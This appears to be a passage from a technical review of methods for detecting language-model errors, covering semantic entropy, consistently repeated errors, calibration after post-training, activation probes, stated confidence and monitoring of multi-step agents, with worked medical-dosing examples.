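| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The knowledge score was no better than chance on trivia, where missing knowledge should be a leading cause of errors. The five copies shared nearly all their weights and learned from the same data, so they may have given the same answers, whether right or wrong. The results on mathematics are harder to interpret, partly because the paper describes two different rules for deciding whether an answer is correct.

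The ambiguity score has a different problem, because rewording a question without changing its meaning leaves any ambiguity in place. One of the paper's examples asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. That question has one answer, yet it received an ambiguity score of 0.72 because the model's answer changed with the wording. A model that is guessing would also change its answer this way, so the score may have predicted trivia errors well because it detected missing knowledge.

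Variation from decoding also depends partly on the model's knowledge. Gemma 3 27B correctly named John Astin as the voice of Gomez in an *Addams Family* cartoon when it used greedy decoding, but sometimes named Ted Cassidy when it sampled. Sampling produced the error only because the model gave Cassidy some probability. Better knowledge would have removed the error, as greedy decoding did.

Taparia and colleagues accept that the three parts overlap and should not be added together. On TriviaQA, 17% of answers were wrong when the ambiguity and decoding scores were both low, and 83% were wrong when both were high. The scores are therefore useful together as warnings, but they are not yet enough to determine which remedy a particular question needs.

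Goloburda and colleagues' sets of related questions offer a better test, because the source of uncertainty is known in advance. No single score was best for every source. Asking a model to state its confidence worked well when some questions were ambiguous, ranking first among the methods for Qwen 2.5 14B and second for Gemma 3 12B. It was of little use when a question had several right answers. Combining scores with different weaknesses might therefore identify the source, a possibility that Goloburda and colleagues leave open.

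### When there is no second answer

Paired training has the strongest guarantees of these methods but also the most demanding data requirement. In their work on higher-order calibration, Ahdritz and colleagues note that health outcomes cannot meet it, because each outcome happens only once per patient. Two doctors can give independent opinions of a scan, but comparing those opinions measures variation in the doctors' judgements, not in the patient's outcome.

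Pooling similar patients does not separate the two uncertainties, because a 50% recovery rate could mean that every patient had an even chance or that half were certain to recover and half certain not to. The same problem arises with elections and company bankruptcies.

Where second answers exist, they have to be independent. Two web pages that copied the same source will agree too often, as will two labels from the same person. If both labels on each truly ambiguous drawing came from one person who never changed their mind, the labels would always match, and the formula would give an epistemic variance of 0.25 instead of 0.

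The epistemic variance also depends on who provides the answers. Suppose a model splits evenly between two possible meanings for every Swahili word. Pairs of answers from dictionaries always agree, so the epistemic variance is 0.25. Pairs of guesses from people who speak no Swahili agree only half the time, so the epistemic variance is 0, even though the model still hasn't learned the meanings.

Comparing models avoids the need for second answers, but models trained on much the same text can have the same gaps and repeat the same mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that disagreement between models then underestimates epistemic uncertainty. If a misconception is common on the web, a larger model and several competitors may all repeat it with confidence. If every model gives a patient a 50% chance of recovery, they may all be missing the same test result.

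## What sampling variation can and cannot warn about

A system that finds disagreement among a model's samples can withhold the answer. Liang and colleagues also describe systems that revise an answer when the supplied documents may not support it, ask the user to clarify an unclear question, or go back over the reasoning. A hospital could also pass the case to a doctor. Withholding a good answer leaves the user with nothing, and a doctor can check only so many cases in a day, so a useful warning method has to leave most good answers unflagged.

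### Four cases from medicine

Suppose a system raises an alarm whenever a model's sampled answers vary. The table shows what happens when the model answers four medical questions in different ways.

| Samples | Question | Model's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and wrong | Which hormone do people with type 1 diabetes lack? | Mostly cortisol or dopamine, sometimes insulin | Correct warning |
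| Varied but all acceptable | Which medication treats type 2 diabetes? | Metformin, sulfonylureas, DPP-4 inhibitors | False alarm |
| Consistent and right | Can an adult take 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol in one dose? | Yes, every time | No alarm, correctly |
| Consistent and wrong | Can an adult take 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day? | Yes, every time | Missed warning |

The diabetes questions come from Tomov and colleagues. The dosing questions come from *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026), which took them from Reddit. Tylenol is a brand of paracetamol, and its label allows 1,000 mg per dose. GPT-4o-mini approved the 2,000 mg doses because it checked only the daily total, against a limit of 4,000 mg.

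An operator can reduce the false alarms by finding out in advance which questions have several acceptable answers. The missed warnings are harder to reduce, because the samples look the same as when the model is right.

Suppose a clinic asks a model 1,000 questions with one right answer each. The clinic samples ten answers to each question, and a nurse checks the model's answer whenever the samples disagree. The model is wrong on 100 questions, and on 30 of those all ten samples give the same wrong answer. It is right on the other 900, but its samples disagree on 135 of them. The nurse checks 205 answers and finds 70 errors. The remaining 795 answers go out unchecked, and 30 of them are wrong.

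Those 30 errors also limit how high the AUROC of semantic entropy can be. Their entropy is zero, so they can at best tie with a right answer. If c is the share of errors on which all samples agree, and u is the same share for right answers, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − c + cu/2

In the clinic, c is 0.3 and u is 0.85, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.83 however well entropy ranks everything else.

### How common are consistent errors?

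*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted consistent errors in nine post-trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. An error was consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more.

If the clinic's next model followed this pattern, it might make only 50 errors, with 30 of them still consistent. The nurse would then catch 20 of 50 errors instead of 70 of 100. If u stayed the same, the highest possible AUROC would fall from 0.83 to 0.66, even though the new model makes fewer errors.

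Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy on each type of error separately, using four models and two sets of questions. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 for consistent ones. The low figures follow largely from the definition of consistent errors, which are those on which the samples agree. A figure below 0.5 means the samples tended to vary more when the model was right than when it made consistent errors.

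Ma and colleagues' case of five identical wrong answers is also not rare. Their results imply that when all of Qwen3-8B's samples agreed, the answer was wrong about 44% of the time on a set of Chinese factual questions and 25% of the time on TriviaQA. For a larger model, ERNIE-21B-A3B, the figures were about 23% and 14%.

A model may repeat an error because it never learned the right answer, but Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found in *HACK* that models also make confident errors when they could produce the right answer. They selected questions that a model answered correctly all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They then asked the same questions with a different introduction, such as a polite request for help or an instruction to be accurate. Between 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction.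 For example, Mistral 7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when told to give replies grounded in facts.

Simhi and colleagues then measured how certain the models were when they made such errors, using the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors fell on the certain side. With semantic entropy alone, the range for the three post-trained models was 15% to 31%. These percentages cover only errors that models made despite having the right answer available, so they are not the overall rate of confident errors.

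In the Mistral models, even more of the errors looked certain when the samples came from temperature 0.5 instead of 1, because a lower temperature makes the most likely answer more frequent, even when it is wrong. For example, if a model gives a one-token wrong answer 80% of the time at temperature 1 and the right answer otherwise, ten samples all agree on the error about 11% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's share rises to 94%, and all ten samples agree on it about 55% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues found that 0.5 was the best temperature for predicting OPT's errors on TriviaQA, so the temperature that best predicts errors on one test can hide more errors on another.

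Rewording the prompt may expose some of these errors. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of prompt introductions on a set of Google queries, using semantic entropy to measure confidence. Of the questions that produced confident errors under at least one introduction in a pair, only 13% to 27% did so under both. That is more overlap than chance would produce, but most of the confident errors disappeared or became less confident under the other introduction.

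### Consistent advice can be unsafe

Kousar and colleagues' test set, DoseBench, contains 230 questions about taking paracetamol or ibuprofen without a prescription. Two annotators used product labels to mark 74 proposed doses as permitted and 114 as prohibited. They marked the other 42 questions as ambiguous, mostly because information was missing. For example, one person asked about taking another 500 mg without saying when they took the first dose.

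Eight models answered each question five times. Depending on the model, an average of 80.5% to 93.6% of the answers to a question matched the model's most common answer, but that answer was right on only 44.8% to 62.2% of questions. Always answering "no" would have been right on 49.6%. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, was right on 54.8%.

These averages show that GPT-5.6-terra made many consistent errors. If one of five answers differs, agreement on that question is at most 80%. The model's average agreement was 93.6%, so its answers varied on at most 32% of questions (6.4/20). It was wrong on 45.2%. Even if it was wrong on all the questions where its answers varied, it must have given the same wrong answer five times on at least 13% of questions, which is 29% of its errors.

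Accuracy also doesn't show how dangerous the errors are. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini had similar accuracy (53.0% and 54.3%), but Qwen approved 14.0% of the prohibited doses and GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2%. Across all eight models, the approval rate for prohibited doses ranged from 14.0% to 60.5%. Entropy can't distinguish a dangerous error from a cautious one, because it depends only on how the answers split. If a dose is prohibited, four answers of "no" and one of "yes" have the same entropy as four of "yes" and one of "no", but following the majority is harmful only in the second case.

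Checking a source is a common response to an alarm, but it helped only partly. When Kousar and colleagues put the drug facts in the prompt, all eight models became more accurate, by a median of 3.7 percentage points. But six of them became worse at recognising that a question lacked information, and the median change in false approvals was zero. A checklist of things to verify reduced false approvals in every model. GPT-5.4-mini stopped approving prohibited doses altogether, but it became so cautious that its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%.

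### How much does post-training damage the signal?

Tomov and colleagues report TriviaQA results for the base and post-trained versions of three models. The table shows how well semantic entropy and their neural-network probe ranked questions by how far the model's answers were from the correct one.

| Model | Semantic entropy: base, post-trained | Probe: base, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.71, 0.73 |
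| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91, 0.76 | 0.73, 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87, 0.73 | 0.69, 0.80 |

Post-training reduced semantic entropy's advantage over chance by more than a third in Gemma and Qwen, without eliminating it, and increased it slightly in Llama. The three developers used different training methods, but three pairs of models are too few to tell which method was responsible.

The probes improved in all three families, and in the post-trained Gemma and Qwen models they outperformed semantic entropy. This suggests the activations still contained information about likely errors that the variation between answers no longer revealed. But Tomov and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so the result does not show that a probe trained on the base model would work on the post-trained version.

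Later stages of post-training can worsen the calibration of one confidence score while improving that of another. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration error on TriviaQA at three stages of OLMo-2 7B's post-training. The error of the model's own token probabilities rose from 0.163 after imitation to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. The error of a confidence score derived from semantic entropy fell from 0.258 to 0.197 and then 0.191 over the same stages.

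### Why a threshold can fail when the ranking survives

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but an alarm goes off only when a score passes a threshold. If a new model halves the entropy on every question and gets the same questions wrong as the old one, AUROC stays the same, but an alarm set for the old model may miss errors it used to catch.

| Model | Entropy when right | Entropy when wrong | AUROC | Errors above a threshold of 0.6 |
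|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.8, 1.0 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| New | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5 | 1 | 0 of 2 |

Entropy ranks the answers perfectly in both models, but a threshold set on the old model flags nothing on the new one. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would fix this. If the new model gave the same wrong answer in every sample whenever it erred, no threshold would help, because the entropy of those errors would be zero.

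To turn a sampling-based score s into a probability, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, A and B, to questions with known answers:

chance of error = 1 / (1 + exp(−(As + B)))

With A = 4 and B = −2.4, the formula gives a 50% chance of error at an entropy of 0.6. If the next model has half the entropy at the same level of risk, its answers with an entropy of 0.3 are wrong half the time, but the old formula would give them only a 23% chance of error.

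Simhi and colleagues found a shift of this kind when they compared Mistral 7B with its post-trained version. About 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or higher in the base model, and about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher in the post-trained version. An operator who wanted to let through no more than a fifth of these errors would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

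Changes to the temperature, the prompt or the kind of question can have the same effect, so the operator needs to retest the threshold after each one. If an alarm misses 20% of errors, the operator needs about 100 known errors to measure that rate with a standard error of four percentage points. Finding 100 errors means checking about 1,000 answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, or about 5,000 from one that is wrong 2% of the time.

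### Using the base model to calibrate the assistant

Base models are often better calibrated than the assistants built from them, and two papers from January 2026 use this to correct the assistant's confidence without labelled answers. In the simpler version of one method, BaseCal, the assistant writes an answer, and the confidence score is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This takes one pass through a second model of the same size, but no repeated sampling.

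The other version avoids running the base model for each answer. Tan, Yang and their co-authors train a single linear layer to estimate the base model's final activations from the assistant's, then use the base model's output layer to turn the estimate into probabilities. This adds almost no computation per answer. The table gives calibration errors on TriviaQA.

| Assistant | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence | Base model reads the answer | Linear layer |
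|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, which the researchers only rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The improvement was also smaller on harder questions. For Llama, the error with the base model was still 0.25 on a set of Google queries and 0.30 on SQuAD.

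On new sets of questions, the linear layer's calibration error barely changed on average, while the error of a temperature fitted to labelled answers rose by an average of 0.089. The linear layer is therefore useful to an operator who cannot label answers for every new task. But average token probability still depends on wording, so a correct answer phrased unusually can get a low score. And if the base model has learned the same misconception as the assistant, it may also give the wrong answer a high probability.

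In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the base model to choose a single temperature for the assistant on multiple-choice questions. When both models chose the same option, their predictions were similar in most layers, but the assistant ended up more confident. Matching its probabilities to the base model's corrects this. When the models chose different options, their predictions diverged sharply at one intermediate layer, and matching the final probabilities could make the assistant underconfident. For these questions, the method gives more weight to matching how each model's support for its answer is spread across the later layers.

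The calibration error fell from 10.8% to 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 16.7% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma 3 27B. A temperature fitted with labelled answers reached 1.5% for Llama and 2.3% for Qwen, so the method recovered most of the possible improvement. Once the temperature is set, the method needs no extra computation and no longer needs the base model.

Applying the same temperature to every question can make an uncertainty threshold meaningful again, but it does little to identify errors the model makes consistently. When each question has two possible answers, it doesn't change the order of the questions by uncertainty, so a confident error still ranks as less uncertain than a hesitant correct answer.

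Both methods need access to a model's weights during setup, and BaseCal also needs the model's activations or a copy of the base model for every answer. A customer who receives only text from a commercial service can't use either method.

### Looking inside the model

Information can be lost at each step from a model's activations to its scores, then to token probabilities, and then to the meanings of sampled answers. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small Qwen model's samples agreed on a wrong answer to a mathematics question, although its activations resembled those associated with uncertainty.

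Ma and colleagues' method, Semantic Energy, uses the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same 73–27 split as scores of 12 and 11. They argue that losing the overall level of the scores matters because scores tend to be higher on material that resembles the training data.

Their method groups samples by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It averages the scores of the chosen tokens in each response, then calculates each group's energy by adding up its responses' averages, dividing by the total number of samples and reversing the sign. Suppose five identical right answers to one question have an average score of 25, and five identical wrong answers to another have an average of 15. Semantic entropy is zero for both questions, but the energies are −25 and −15, and the higher energy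 marks the wrong answer as less certain.

On questions where all samples agreed, Semantic Energy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67 for the two models tested, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy. Over all questions, the gain was 3 to 6 percentage points. The method gives some warning where entropy gives none, but it still ranks many of these errors wrongly. Training also doesn't guarantee higher scores on familiar material, because the standard loss depends only on probabilities, which stay the same when every score shifts by the same amount.

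Probes do better, but they need labelled training examples. In Tan and colleagues' 2025 tests on consistent errors, probes of the answering model's activations had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same kind of question, and 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75.

The same researchers then ran the answer through a second model and combined a probe of its activations with the original probe. This raised the range to 0.81–0.93 on familiar kinds of question and 0.79–0.88 on unfamiliar ones. The second model helps because models often make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the detection of Qwen2.5-7B's consistent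 errors on science questions from 0.825 to as much as 0.845, and Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879.

### Asking for confidence

Asking a model how confident it is takes only a few extra tokens and works with any commercial service. But on DoseBench, the calibration error of stated confidence ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and average confidence was only modestly lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

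Training can improve these statements. Jenane and colleagues sampled several answers to each training question, measured how much the answers varied in meaning and used Platt scaling to convert the result into a chance of error. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state that chance after reading a question and its own answer. The reward was highest when the stated figure came within five percentage points of the one calculated from the samples.

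On trivia and Google queries, the stated uncertainty's calibration error fell from 42.0% to 7.2%, and its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82. On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, the error fell from 32.2% to 3.2%, but the AUROC reached only 0.67. Repeated sampling and labelled answers are needed only before and during training. Afterwards, the model writes brief reasoning and one number for each answer.

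The method inherits the main weakness of sampling. When all the training samples give the same wrong answer, the target is a low chance of error, so the model is rewarded for stating high confidence in its mistake. Jenane and colleagues also trained a version on whether each answer was actually right, which avoids this problem. That version ranked errors slightly better on trivia and Google queries (AUROC 0.83), but its calibration error was 15.7% on those questions and 33.3% on mathematics. They tested only one model and did not report results for consistent errors separately.

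### Agents that act over many steps

DoseBench and BaseCal test answers to single questions, but many systems now carry out long tasks, where the chance of a false alarm accumulates over the steps. If an alarm wrongly interrupts 5% of correct steps, and the steps are independent, it will interrupt 64% of faultless 20-step tasks. To interrupt only 10% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. An operator could reach that rate by raising the alarm's threshold, but the alarm would then miss more errors.

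An early mistake can also make later samples agree. Suppose an agent managing a patient's prescriptions misreads a dose of 50 mg as 500 mg and writes the wrong figure in its notes. If a monitor samples the next step ten times, all ten samples are based on the same note and may well repeat the figure. Sampling when the agent first read the prescription would have had a better chance of exposing the mistake, but only if those samples had disagreed. Checking the note against the original prescription would catch the error even if every sample agreed.
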